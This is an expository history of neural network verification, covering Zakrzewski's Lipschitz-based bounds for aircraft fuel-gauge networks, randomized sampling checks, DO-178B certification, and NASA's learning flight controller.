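# Neural network verification from early aviation research to proofs of adversarial robustness

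## What it means to verify a neural network, and why aviation asked first

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The field borrows from optimization, logic and software engineering. Around 2000, some researchers in the field wanted to put networks into aircraft. Since the mid-2010s, much of the work has concerned image classifiers and the small changes to an image that make them fail.

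### A trained network as a function

Most of the networks in this history are feedforward networks. Numbers go in at one end, pass through an ordered sequence of layers and come out at the other end, and no signal path leads back to an earlier layer. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In the notation of Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey first issued in 2023, unit $i$ of layer $l$ computes

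$$h_i^l = \sigma^l\left(w_i^l \cdot h^{l-1} + b_i^l\right),$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the bias, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $h^0$ is the input $x$. Early aerospace networks often used the hyperbolic tangent for $\sigma$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. The most common choice now is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Without the activation functions all the layers would collapse into a single linear formula plus a constant, and nobody would need a special theory to check it.

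Training sets the weights and biases. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct outputs for a collection of examples and adjusts these parameters to reduce the difference. After training, the parameters are fixed and the network is "merely a function", as Huchette and colleagues put it, however mysterious the process that produced it.

A very small network is enough to show what there is to prove. It has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

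$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose an engineer needs the output never to exceed 1.5. This requirement is an input-output property, a claim that $f(x)$ lies in a set $Y$ for every $x$ in a set $X$. Here $X$ is the interval from 0 to 2 and $Y$ is every number up to 1.5. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, defines the verification problem this way, with $X$ and $Y$ restricted to sets that linear constraints can describe. The form is general enough to include local robustness, the property that dominates the later literature, where $X$ is the set of all slight alterations of one photograph and $Y$ is the set of outputs that keep its label.

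### Testing and proof

The obvious way to check the little network is to run it. At $x$ = 0, 1 and 2 the outputs are 0, 1 and 1, all safely below 1.5. But these three results leave $x$ = 1.3 completely open. Three more ReLU units could add the term

$$100\left[\max(0, x-1.2) - 2\max(0, x-1.3) + \max(0, x-1.4)\right],$$

which is zero everywhere except between 1.2 and 1.4, where it rises to a spike of height 10. The altered network passes the same three tests and outputs 11 at $x$ = 1.3. This is a caricature of a real worry: a network trained too hard on its examples can fit them perfectly and do something strange in between.

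More test points make the gaps between them smaller, which may well be good enough for a network with one input but not for a network with many. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard set of test images, have 28 × 28 pixels each. Even if every pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$. That is too many to test one by one, which *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) gives as the reason why verifiers compute with whole sets of inputs at once. To do this, a verifier needs access to the network's internals. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that formal verification requires a much closer understanding of the system than testing does and usually takes more resources.

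There is also a middle way, which keeps the test points and adds one fact about the function, a Lipschitz constant. This is a number $K$ such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. For the little network $K$ = 1, because its graph is nowhere steeper than 1. The output is 1 at both $x$ = 1 and $x$ = 2, and it can rise at a rate of at most 1 from either end, so it can reach at most 1.5, halfway between them. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 1 between 0 and 1. Three evaluations and one constant therefore prove the property for infinitely many inputs. The version with the spike has $K$ = 100, which raises the ceiling between 1 and 2 to 51, so the proof correctly fails.

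This is the central idea of Zakrzewski's 1999 patent application, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, which evaluates the network on a large, evenly spaced grid and uses Lipschitz constants to bound its output between the grid points. Any number larger than the smallest valid $K$ is also a valid Lipschitz constant, but it gives a looser bound. With $K$ = 2, the upper bound for the small network rises to 2 and the three points are no longer enough to prove the property, although the network has not changed and the property is still true.

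That failure illustrates the two standards for judging verifiers, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. The check with $K$ = 2 is sound because it certified nothing false, although it failed to prove a true claim. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Splitting the inputs at $x$ = 1 gives a complete method for the small network. Below $x$ = 1 the second unit is off and $f(x) = x$; above $x$ = 1 both units are on and $f(x) = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The output never exceeds 1.5 in either case, which proves the claim.

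Splitting into cases works for any ReLU network in principle, but each unit may be on or off, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations. In the worst case, the running time of complete methods grows exponentially. Meng and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and reasonable running time. Early tools were sound and complete but could take very long to run. Later ones mostly gave up completeness, on the view that a false certificate is worse than a missing one. A negative answer from an incomplete verifier therefore means only that the property was not proved, not that the network is unsafe, so interpreting a result requires knowing which kind of tool produced it.

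Soundness is also conditional. The proofs usually treat weights and sums as exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Meng and colleagues surveyed 39 works and identified only a few that accounted for the rounding.

### What civil flight software had to show

In the 1990s, verification mattered more for a neural network in an aircraft than for one that sorted mail, because a regulator had to approve the aircraft's software before it could be used. Zakrzewski (2001) wrote in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* that new algorithms in civil aviation undergo "the utmost scrutiny" before approval, and that neural networks' reputation for unpredictability had kept them out of safety-critical work.

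The scrutiny followed DO-178B, "Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification", which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 1992. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls DO-178B the primary guidance on software design assurance. Its successor, DO-178C, covers all of development, from planning to verification. It sorts software into levels from A, the most critical, to E, the least (*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, 2023).

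Under the standard, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements and an architecture, and write code from those. They must be able to trace each step to the next and back, so that every requirement ends up in the code and no code lacks a requirement, since such code might do something nobody asked for. Tests must cover the requirements and, for more critical software, the structure of the code as well, because untested code might behave in unexpected ways. Statement coverage, for example, means that every statement in the program has run in at least one test.

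In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement, such as showing a warning when a sensor reading goes out of range, to particular lines of code. A trained network breaks this chain because no weight corresponds to a sentence in the requirements. The weights come from the training data and the training algorithm, and Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that these numbers matter at least as much as the code that processes them. The code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a reviewer who reads it learns almost nothing about what the network will do.

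Measuring coverage does not help either. Nearly any single input makes the computer run all of that short routine, so a developer can reach full statement coverage with a handful of tests and still have no evidence about the spike at 1.3. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an attempt to meet the standard's objectives for a network that reads airport signs, leaves structural coverage of the network code out of its scope because the measure is not representative.

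The problem is that the engineer has no readable path from the requirement to the weights. Some writers attribute it to randomness, but Zakrzewski explained in 1999 that although training can be unpredictable, a network always operates deterministically after training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report from European certification work, according to which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". That seems right, but the paper also claims that a trained network violates the assumption that the same input always produces the same output, which is wrong for a feedforward network with fixed weights.

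He concluded that certifying such a network should be no harder than certifying a look-up table, a grid of stored values with interpolation between them, which flight software had long used for the same jobs. This is a little too optimistic. Engineers can bound a look-up table's output by inspecting the stored entries, since every interpolated value lies between its neighbours. Inspecting a network's weights gives no such bound, which is why he needed the Lipschitz argument.

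Still, the comparison suggests a way around the broken chain of traceability. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, inspection often cannot trace a network to its requirements, so one has to demonstrate that the network behaves as specified. An input-output property is a requirement on behaviour, and a proof of it holds however the weights were produced. This approach depends on someone being able to write $Y$ down, which is feasible for a network that estimates how much fuel is in a tank because a trusted table or model already exists to compare it with.

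### Networks that keep learning

So far the function $f$ has stood still. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a NASA guide, separate two sorts of network on exactly this point. A pre-trained, or static, network does not change during operation. An online-learning network, which they also call dynamic, does. (The vocabulary is slippery: for Zakrzewski a "dynamic" network is a recurrent one, with signals that loop back, whether or not its weights change.)

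A controller that learns in flight might save an aircraft that a fixed controller would lose, for example by adjusting to a stuck rudder. But learning also makes the controller harder to verify. The property "for every $x$ in $X$, $f(x)$ lies in $Y$" assumes a single function $f$. An online-learning network computes a different $f$ after every update, depending on everything that has happened during the flight, so a proof about the weights at take-off may no longer apply ten minutes later.

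Wilkinson and colleagues explain what this means under DO-178B. The adjustable parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many settings, and no review or test can show that the system meets its requirements under all of them. Even the correct result of a test is hard to specify, because the system's exact state has evolved through learning and nobody can observe it. It is also uncertain whether the learning will settle down and whether the aircraft will stay stable while it does. A proof must therefore cover the learning rule together with the aircraft it controls, and bounds on a fixed formula are not enough for that. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, nevertheless held learning controllers to the full standard, writing that they "must be proven to be highly safe and reliable"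 before safety-critical use.

The two early lines of aviation research used different kinds of networks. Engineers working on fuel gauges had static networks, so they could aim for guaranteed bounds. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), an experimental flight controller, contained both static networks and networks that learned online. The guide by Mackall and colleagues concentrates on the pre-trained part and states that it does not cover online learning comprehensively.

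NASA's engineers also used the word "verification" more broadly. Mackall and colleagues use it for the process of ensuring that software satisfies its requirements, which includes contracts, staffing, design reviews, code, integration and documentation. Proof over a set of inputs would be a small part of this process, so a paper from this period with "verification" in its title may contain no proof.

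### The usual account of the field's origin

Huchette and colleagues write that in the early 2000s researchers began to recognize the importance of rigorously verifying the behaviour of neural networks, "mainly in aviation-related applications". They cite a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski and a 2003 work by Johann Schumann of NASA and colleagues. Later, Szegedy and colleagues and then Goodfellow and colleagues observed that small, targeted changes to an input can drastically alter a network's output, which raised concern about using such networks where failure is dangerous.

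Meng and colleagues give a different history. They trace the verification and validation of neural networks back "decades" but don't mention aircraft, and they say that research on verifying properties of deep networks began with adversarial robustness.

Both are passing remarks in surveys about technique, and two citations are weak evidence for an origin. But the account that mentions aviation is specific enough to check. An earlier proof about a network, or one from another industry, would count against its first half. Its second half needs evidence that the discovery of adversarial examples changed what researchers were trying to prove. The phrase "more recently" also leaves unclear whether the later researchers drew on the earlier work or started again.

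## Proving bounds for networks that replace look-up tables, 1999–2004

The 2001 paper that Huchette and colleagues cite as an early example grew out of work on aircraft fuel gauges. Radoslaw Zakrzewski wrote it while working in Vermont for the fuel and utility systems division of Goodrich, an aerospace supplier. No sensor can directly measure the mass of fuel in a moving tank. Rabelo, Walker and Zakrewski (2003), in *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network* (the patent misspells Zakrzewski's name), explain that a gauge has to infer the mass from other quantities, such as the height of the fuel, its density and the acceleration of the aircraft. In December 1997, Simmonds Precision Products, the Goodrich business that held the patents, had applied for a patent on a gauge that made this inference with a static neural network, so Zakrzewski had a concrete design to verify.

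Zakrzewski described his method most fully in the US patent application he filed two years later. *Method of veryfing pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* (2003), the European version, gives the filing date as 16 December 1999 and the international publication date as June 2001. The conference paper, which he presented in Washington the same year, uses the same combination of a test grid and maximal growth rates.

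The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) had already listed the paper among the first attempts at rigorous verification, with avionics as the main motive. Its short history follows much the same order as the one by Huchette and colleagues, so the two may not be independent evidence about the field's origin. The patent is better evidence of the motive, because in it Zakrzewski names flight software as the purpose, but it can't show that nobody attempted such verification earlier.

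### The table and its replacement

The grid of a look-up table divides the inputs into box-shaped cells, and the software interpolates by taking a weighted average of the values stored at a cell's corners. In one of Zakrzewski's examples, the inputs are three coefficients that describe the plane of the fuel surface, and the output is the quantity of fuel.

The drawback of the table is its size. With 101 points on each of three axes, it holds 1,030,301 values, and each additional input multiplies that number by 101. A network with $n$ inputs and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of $p$ units has only $np + 2p + 1$ weights and biases. With three inputs and 30 hidden units, that is 151 numbers, although whether 30 units are accurate enough depends on the tank.

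Zakrzewski assumed that the table had already been validated and that its value at any input was available during the check. He also assumed that every input lies inside a known rectangle $R$, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Table software normally moves any input outside $R$ to a nearby point inside it, and the network's software would do the same. The method does not cover networks that keep learning in flight.

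Call the network $f$ and the table $\varphi$. The aim is to find numbers for which, at every $x$ in $R$,

$$M_{lo} \le f(x) \le M_{up} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_{lo} \le f(x) - \varphi(x) \le E_{up}.$$

The bounds on the output protect other software that might misbehave if it received an absurd fuel figure. But a network could satisfy them and still report a half-full tank as full. The bounds on the error rule this out if they are narrow enough, because they guarantee that the network matches the table to within a known tolerance everywhere in $R$. Zakrzewski's claim that the network and the table are equally certifiable depends on this guarantee.

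### From the corners of a cell to everything inside it

A crude bound on the output is easy to compute. The hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, so the output of a network built from it can't differ from the output bias by more than the sum of the absolute output weights. This holds for any input, but the resulting range may be much wider than the network's actual range on $R$. To get a tighter bound, Zakrzewski computed a Lipschitz constant from the weights.

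Suppose the input moves by a distance $d$. The weighted sum inside a hidden unit changes by at most $d$ times the length of that unit's weight vector. The activation function multiplies this change by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic function, another S-shaped curve. The output weight then scales the result. Adding up the contributions of all $p$ hidden units gives

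$$K_f = \gamma'_{max} \sum_{k=1}^{p} |w_k^{(o)}| \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(w_{k,i}^{(h)}\right)^2},$$

where $\gamma'_{max}$ is the steepest slope, $w^{(h)}$ are the hidden weights and $w^{(o)}$ the output weights. Take two hyperbolic-tangent units with hidden weights (3, 4) and (0, 1) and output weights 0.3 and 0.5. The weight vectors have lengths 5 and 1, so $K_f$ = 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

This constant is safe but often larger than necessary, because the formula assumes that every unit is at its steepest at once and that no contributions cancel. Zakrzewski also derived alternatives, including one that multiplies the norms of the two weight matrices (a norm here is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector), much as the 2013 paper on adversarial examples later did for deeper networks. In the two-unit example it gives about 2.95. The sum was also usually lower in his computer trials,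 and he advised calculating all the variants and keeping the smallest. Within one small cell, most units stay well below their steepest slope, so a separate constant for each cell is lower still, but it requires a new calculation for every cell.

The check needs a matrix norm, and computing one exactly requires eigenvalues, which numerical packages find by iteration. He suspected that a regulator might want the eigenvalue routine certified too, so he offered a cruder formula that uses only elementary arithmetic but can overestimate the norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt{p}$.

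Once $K$ is known, upper and lower bounds follow in the same way as the upper bound for the small ReLU network. Suppose a network has one input, a cell has width 0.1, $K$ = 2, and the output is 1.0 at the left corner and 1.1 at the right. At a distance $t$ from the left corner, the output is at most $1.0 + 2t$. Because it must equal 1.1 at the right corner, it also can't exceed $1.1 + 2(0.1 - t)$. These two lines cross at $t$ = 0.075, where both equal 1.15. The corresponding lower bounds, $1.0 - 2t$ and $1.1 - 2(0.1 - t)$, cross at $t$ = 0.025, where both equal 0.95. Given $K$, two evaluations of the network are therefore enough to prove that its output lies between 0.95 and 1.15 throughout the cell.

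With $n$ inputs a cell has $2^n$ corners, and each of them gives an inequality of this kind. Zakrzewski averaged them all:

$$\bar{y} - K_f D_{max} \le f(x) \le \bar{y} + K_f D_{max}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the corner values, and $D_{max}$ is the largest average distance from a point in the cell to the corners. In one dimension $D_{max}$ is half the cell's width, so the example becomes 1.05 ± 2 × 0.05, the same answer as before. With three inputs and equal steps of length $\Delta$, $D_{max}$ is about $1.12\Delta$.

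Averaging makes the bound looser when there is more than one input. For a square cell with the same value at all four corners, the formula limits the output's deviation from that value to about $0.85K\Delta$, while the four inequalities together limit it to $0.71K\Delta$. The looser bound is still sound, and the engineer does not have to work out where the inequalities meet in many dimensions.

The lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all the cells are then valid for the whole of $R$. If the margin is too wide to be useful, the engineer can shorten the steps along some or all of the axes and repeat the procedure, reusing the earlier evaluations.

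### Why the error needs gradients

The same reasoning can bound the difference between the network and the table, but the bound is poor. The difference can change no faster than the sum of the two functions' growth rates, and that sum may be large even when the functions rise and fall together and their difference changes little.

The one-dimensional cell shows how much this loosens the bound. If the table holds 0.99 and 1.09 at the corners, the network is too high by 0.01 at both. The table's slope in the cell is 1 and the network's is at most 2, so the difference could change at a rate of up to 3. The bound on the error is then 0.01 ± 3 × 0.05, or from −0.14 to 0.16. The network is off by 1% at the corners, but the bound only limits its error between them to about 15%.

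Zakrzewski's remedy was to use the gradients (the slopes in each input direction) at the corners as well as the values. He needed a second sort of Lipschitz constant, written $K'$, which limits how fast the gradient itself can change. For the network it again comes from the weights, together with the largest second derivative of the activation function. For the table it comes from differences between neighbouring entries. The resulting bound on the error in a cell is

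$$\bar{e} + G_{min} D_{max} - \tfrac{1}{2}(K'_f + K'_\varphi) D^{(2)}_{max} \le f(x) - \varphi(x) \le \bar{e} + G_{max} D_{max} + \tfrac{1}{2}(K'_f + K'_\varphi) D^{(2)}_{max},$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the mean error at the corners and $D^{(2)}_{max}$ is the largest average squared distance to the corners. $G_{min}$ and $G_{max}$ bound the slope of the error along any line from a corner into the cell.

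Suppose the network's slope is 1.1 at the left corner and 0.9 at the right, with $K'_f$ = 3. A table with one input is a straight line inside each cell, so $K'_\varphi$ = 0. Moving into the cell from either corner, the error rises with a slope of 0.1, so both $G$ terms contribute 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The curvature term is ½ × 3 × 0.005 = 0.0075. The error therefore lies between 0.0075 and 0.0225, a range one-twentieth as wide as the one from growth rates alone.

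The improvement depends on how well the network was trained. A network that matches both the table's values and its slopes has small $G$ terms. The curvature term is proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing divides it by four.

A look-up table has no gradient at the kinks where its cells meet, and the formula works only where there is one. The verification grid must therefore match the table's own grid or subdivide it. The network saves memory on the aircraft, but verifying it on the ground still takes at least one evaluation for every entry in the table.

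This takes little computation for low-dimensional problems. Dividing each axis into 100 cells takes 101 points, so three inputs need $101^3$, or about 1.03 million, evaluations. In a later patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, Zakrzewski (2004) estimated that a 2 GHz machine could evaluate a simple network 20 million times a second. At that rate, the whole grid takes about 0.05 seconds. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of evaluations by nearly eight, which raises the time to about 0.4 seconds.

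### Polynomial networks and a tool for the FAA

In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) applied the method, previously used for fuel gauges, to polynomial neural networks, whose units compute polynomials of their inputs instead of S-shaped curves. Hull worked at Barron Associates, an engineering firm in Virginia. The networks were intended to replace look-up tables in flight control, where a wrong output can move a control surface.

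The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is bounded, but the slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which grows without limit. A polynomial network therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant only on a bounded set of inputs, and $K$ depends on the limits of the rectangle. Hull and colleagues obtained guaranteed bounds on both the output and the error of multilayer polynomial networks.

They had also built the method into a software tool, which they reported was "in the process of being qualified by the FAA". Under DO-178B, a tool needs qualification if developers want to rely on its results instead of doing the check themselves. Qualification would have let an engineer present the tool's bounds as evidence about a network without repeating the analysis by hand, but it would not have certified any particular network or an aircraft that carried one.

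It is unclear whether the FAA ever completed the qualification. The lack of a known outcome doesn't mean the agency refused, since a supplier can drop a tool for commercial reasons and a successful qualification may go unpublished. The 2002 paper does show that the method had reached the agency within three years of the patent filing.

### Noisy sensors and the model behind the proof

A network that replaces a look-up table takes the same inputs as the table, which gives the correct output for each one. The network gauge Simmonds designed was harder to check because it used raw sensor readings, and laying a grid over those readings causes two problems.

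Readings from two probes in the same tank rise and fall together, so many combinations cannot occur, and the possible readings form an irregular region rather than a rectangle. The readings also contain noise, and nobody knows the best estimate for a given set of noisy readings, so there is no $\varphi$ to compare the network with.

Zakrzewski avoided both problems by laying the grid over the physical state of the tank instead. In his example, the state $x$ consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. These five quantities can vary independently, so their ranges form a rectangle. For each state, a computer model of the tank calculates the true fuel quantity $\varphi(x)$ and the readings $\psi(x)$ that perfect sensors would give. Feeding these readings into the network gives a function from state to estimate, $F(x)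 = f(\psi(x))$, and the earlier procedure applies to $F$ and $\varphi$ with little change. The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is at most $K_f K_\psi$, because the sensor model can magnify a change in the state by a factor of up to $K_\psi$, and the network can magnify the resulting change in the readings by up to $K_f$.

Zakrzewski assumed a maximum error for each sensor instead of treating the noise statistically. He combined these maximums into a maximum size $\zeta_{max}$ for the whole vector of errors, and widened the final bounds by $K_f \zeta_{max}$ on each side. If four sensors can each be wrong by 0.005 in suitable units, then $\zeta_{max}$ is 0.01, and with $K_f$ = 2 the bounds widen by 0.02 in each direction. A finer grid can't reduce this widening. He presented the extension in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002) at a conference in Honolulu, two and a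 half years after filing it with the patent office.

All of these guarantees are relative to the model. The proof covers a network compared with a table, or with a simulated tank, and it carries over to the real tank only as far as the table or the simulation is right. Zakrzewski was explicit about this. He suggested that the authorities might have to certify the simulation and the physical sensors along with the network. He also proposed assuming larger sensor errors, so that the noise term would absorb the difference between modelled and actual readings. That is a reasonable repair if someone can say how large the difference gets. The proof itself gives no help with this, and every bit of added allowance comes back multiplied by $K_f$. (Rounding in the computer's arithmetic was another gap, which he mentioned and did not expect to cause much trouble.)

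His own company's work includes a case where the model was too simple. Rabelo and colleagues observed that a static network receives only the sensor readings from a single moment. When the aircraft turns or accelerates, the fuel sloshes and the fuel sensors lag behind the attitude readings. The network then receives combinations of readings that did not occur in its training, and its estimate of the fuel quantity may be wrong. A proof that assumed still fuel would remain mathematically valid even when the gauge was wrong.

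Their solution was a time-delay network, which takes recent readings as inputs as well as current ones. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it is still an ordinary function, and the grid method applies in principle. But each past reading adds an input. Four probes, each with a current reading and two past ones, make twelve inputs, and a grid with only 21 points per input would have about $7 \times 10^{15}$ nodes. At 20 million evaluations a second, checking them all would take more than eleven years.

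Zakrzewski published a similar calculation in 2004, with 20 intervals per axis throughout:

| Dimensions | Grid points | Time at 20 million evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | about 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

The five-dimensional case matches the tank example, and he estimated that the grids for a fuel-gauging application would have one million to ten million points. The deterministic method therefore suited the problem he had invented it for, but few larger ones.

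### Random samples instead of a grid

For higher dimensions, Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, proposed testing the network at random points and estimating the probability that it breaks its limits. This method cannot establish with certainty that the network stays within them. He later received a US patent on the procedure, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2011).

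Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a randomly drawn input violates the required bounds. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $M$ of them is $(1-p)^M$. Choose a failure rate $\varepsilon$ to rule out and a small number $\delta$ for the risk of being misled. Requiring $(1-\varepsilon)^M \le \delta$ gives

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - \varepsilon)}.$$

For a failure rate of 0.1% ($\varepsilon$ = 0.001) and 99% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.01), the formula gives 4,603 samples. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs, so a network with 200 inputs needs no more samples than a network with two, although each evaluation takes longer.

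The low count applies only if the network fails on none of the samples. The Chernoff bound holds for any number of failures, but it would require about 2.3 million samples for the same two figures, because its sample count grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$. Zakrzewski saw that this more general bound was wasteful here. A verifier doesn't need a precise estimate of a high failure rate, because a network that fails often will be rejected anyway.

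Passing a test of 4,603 samples is much weaker than a proof for every input. A network that fails on 0.1% or more of inputs would pass the test at most 1% of the time. If a faulty region covers one ten-thousandth of the inputs, all the samples will miss it about 63% of the time. The grid method can't miss such a region in this way, because the region's steep slopes raise $K$, as the spike at 1.3 did.

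The 99% should also not be read as the probability that the network is good. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely the various failure rates were before the test. Zakrzewski worked through the case where all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. He considered this assumption very conservative, since it makes a network that fails 95% of the time as plausible as one that fails 5% of the time. After $M$ clean samples, the expected failure rate is then $1/(M+2)$, or about 0.02% for 4,603 samples. He warned that a different starting assumption can change the answer a great deal.

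Another assumption is that the samples represent the inputs an aircraft meets in service. A failure rate of 0.1% means failure on 0.1% of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, and the inputs in service may be distributed quite differently. He granted this but replied that the reliability calculations behind any aircraft certification rest on similar assumptions.

Aviation requires far lower rates than 0.1%. Zakrzewski took $10^{-9}$ as the typical limit for a safety-critical system. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at that value, the formula requires about 20 billion samples, which take less than six hours at a microsecond each. He presented this as feasible, which it is if the limit applies to a single evaluation of the network. But he noted that such limits usually apply to an hour of flight, and a gauge that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 estimates in that time. Each estimate's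 probability of failure can then be at most about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$. (The application gives $2.78 \times 10^{-13}$, an arithmetic error.) Showing this with the same confidence would take about 750 trillion samples, or almost 24 years on one processor at the same speed.

He answered that one bad estimate would probably do no harm, because the software downstream filters out brief disturbances. If it took three bad estimates in a row to cause a system failure, and they were independent, a failure probability of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per estimate would be enough, and fewer than a million samples could support it. He conceded that they are not independent. A tenth of a second later the tank is in nearly the same state, so a network that has just given a wrong answer is quite likely to give another. A usable figure would require a model of how the aircraft moves through its states, which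 he left to the designers of each system.

He expected the authorities to be hard to persuade, since deterministic verification was a long-standing principle for software. His best argument was that the simulation only approximates the aircraft, with an error that engineers can describe only probabilistically. Even a perfect proof against the simulation would therefore leave a statistical doubt about the real system, and a further doubt of one in a billion would hardly matter.

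He also compared the network to a sensor, whose occasional errors engineers already treat statistically. This comparison is less convincing because random noise varies between aircraft and over time, so averaging and spare sensors can reduce it, whereas a faulty region in a fixed network produces the same wrong answer every time any aircraft running the software enters that state. A second copy of the network would make the same error.

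## Checking NASA's learning flight controller, 1997–2016

Zakrzewski's bounds held only for networks with fixed weights, but NASA wanted to fly networks that kept learning. Mackall and colleagues explained why in their 2002 guide. Over the previous thirty years, major flight control failures on at least ten aircraft had killed more than 1,100 people. Crews had managed to land a few severely damaged aircraft, and Bomben, Smolka and colleagues credited those landings to great skill and luck in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. NASA designed the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) to make such landings depend less on skill and luck.

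NASA's engineers could not prove that such a controller would cope with every failure. Instead, they defined a process for developing it, tested it in simulators, and equipped the network in flight with limits and monitors that could switch it off. A few analyses were aimed at mathematical guarantees, but they covered only parts of the system.

### Two generations of controller

The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards (small movable surfaces ahead of the wing) and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. Because every command passed through a computer, software could imitate damage in flight, for instance by locking one side of the tail in place.

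The controller used numbers called stability and control derivatives. Some of them measure changes in pitching moment, the turning force that raises or lowers the nose. One is the change for each degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and another is the change for each degree of movement of the stabilators, the movable tail surfaces. The derivatives vary with speed and altitude, so simulations keep them in large tables. In the first-generation IFCS, a static network trained on wind-tunnel data replaced those tables and supplied 26 derivatives. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) explained that the network needed so little memory that the controller could use the aircraft's whole aerodynamic database.

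The stored derivatives describe an undamaged aircraft. Suppose the static network gives a stabilator derivative of −0.010 per degree, and damage to the tail has weakened the real value to −0.006. An identification algorithm estimates the new value from the sensor readings and passes the difference, 0.004, to an online-learning network. That network stores the correction with the flight condition, so it can reuse it when the aircraft returns to a similar speed and altitude. The controller then recalculates its feedback gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error, and commands 5 degrees of stabilator for a pitching moment that used to take 3.

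The online-learning network was a dynamic cell structure, a set of linked nodes that each represent a region of flight conditions. For any input, it returns the output of the nearest node. Learning moves the nodes, adds new ones, and strengthens or removes the links between them.

The second generation, which flew in 2006, had no identification step and needed no information about what had failed. It ran a simplified model of the aircraft in reverse to calculate which control-surface movements should produce the rotation the pilot had asked for. A reference model calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the same stick movement. When the real aircraft's response differed from the reference, three networks (one each for roll, pitch and yaw) adjusted their weights and added corrections to the commands until the difference shrank.

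Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe the design as a sigma-pi network. It passes the inputs through simple fixed functions, multiplies the results together in various combinations, and takes a weighted sum:

$$u = \sum_j w_j\, \beta_j(x).$$

Here $\beta_j(x)$ are the products, $w_j$ are the weights and $u$ is the correction. Learning changes only the weights. The first-generation network learned how the aircraft's responses had changed, whereas these networks learned directly what to add to each command.

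### Rules for developing the network

Two years before the controller's first flights, NASA funded a study of how to verify it. In *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, Broderick (1997), a graduate student at Loyola Marymount University, checked each phase of NASA's software assurance standard to see how much would still apply to a neural network. Much of it did, including the reviews at the end of each phase and the final acceptance test. He thought engineers could not test a network by examining its internal workings, the way they test ordinary code, because the untrained software contains only a structure and some arithmetic.

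Broderick proposed to set aside 20% of the training data for testing and to check six characteristics: the size of the error, sensitivity to the inputs, the limits on acceptable inputs, gradual loss of performance near those limits, tolerance of missing inputs, and safety. Safety meant that the output would never harm the pilot or the aircraft. That is a claim about every possible input, and he had only test cases and statistics to support it. He also warned that a network that kept training in service could become brittle, and he recommended a maintenance programme like those for hardware.

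Mackall and colleagues took the same general approach five years later. They disagreed with Broderick about internal testing, because NASA had since divided the code into modules that engineers could test separately. But these tests cover only the routine that does the arithmetic, so the team relied on checks of the network's training and outputs to assess what it had learned.

The training data must cover all the conditions in which the network will operate. As a rule of thumb, the number of examples needed is the number of weights and biases divided by the permitted error. The fuel-gauge network, with 151 weights and biases, would need about 15,000 examples for an error of 1%.

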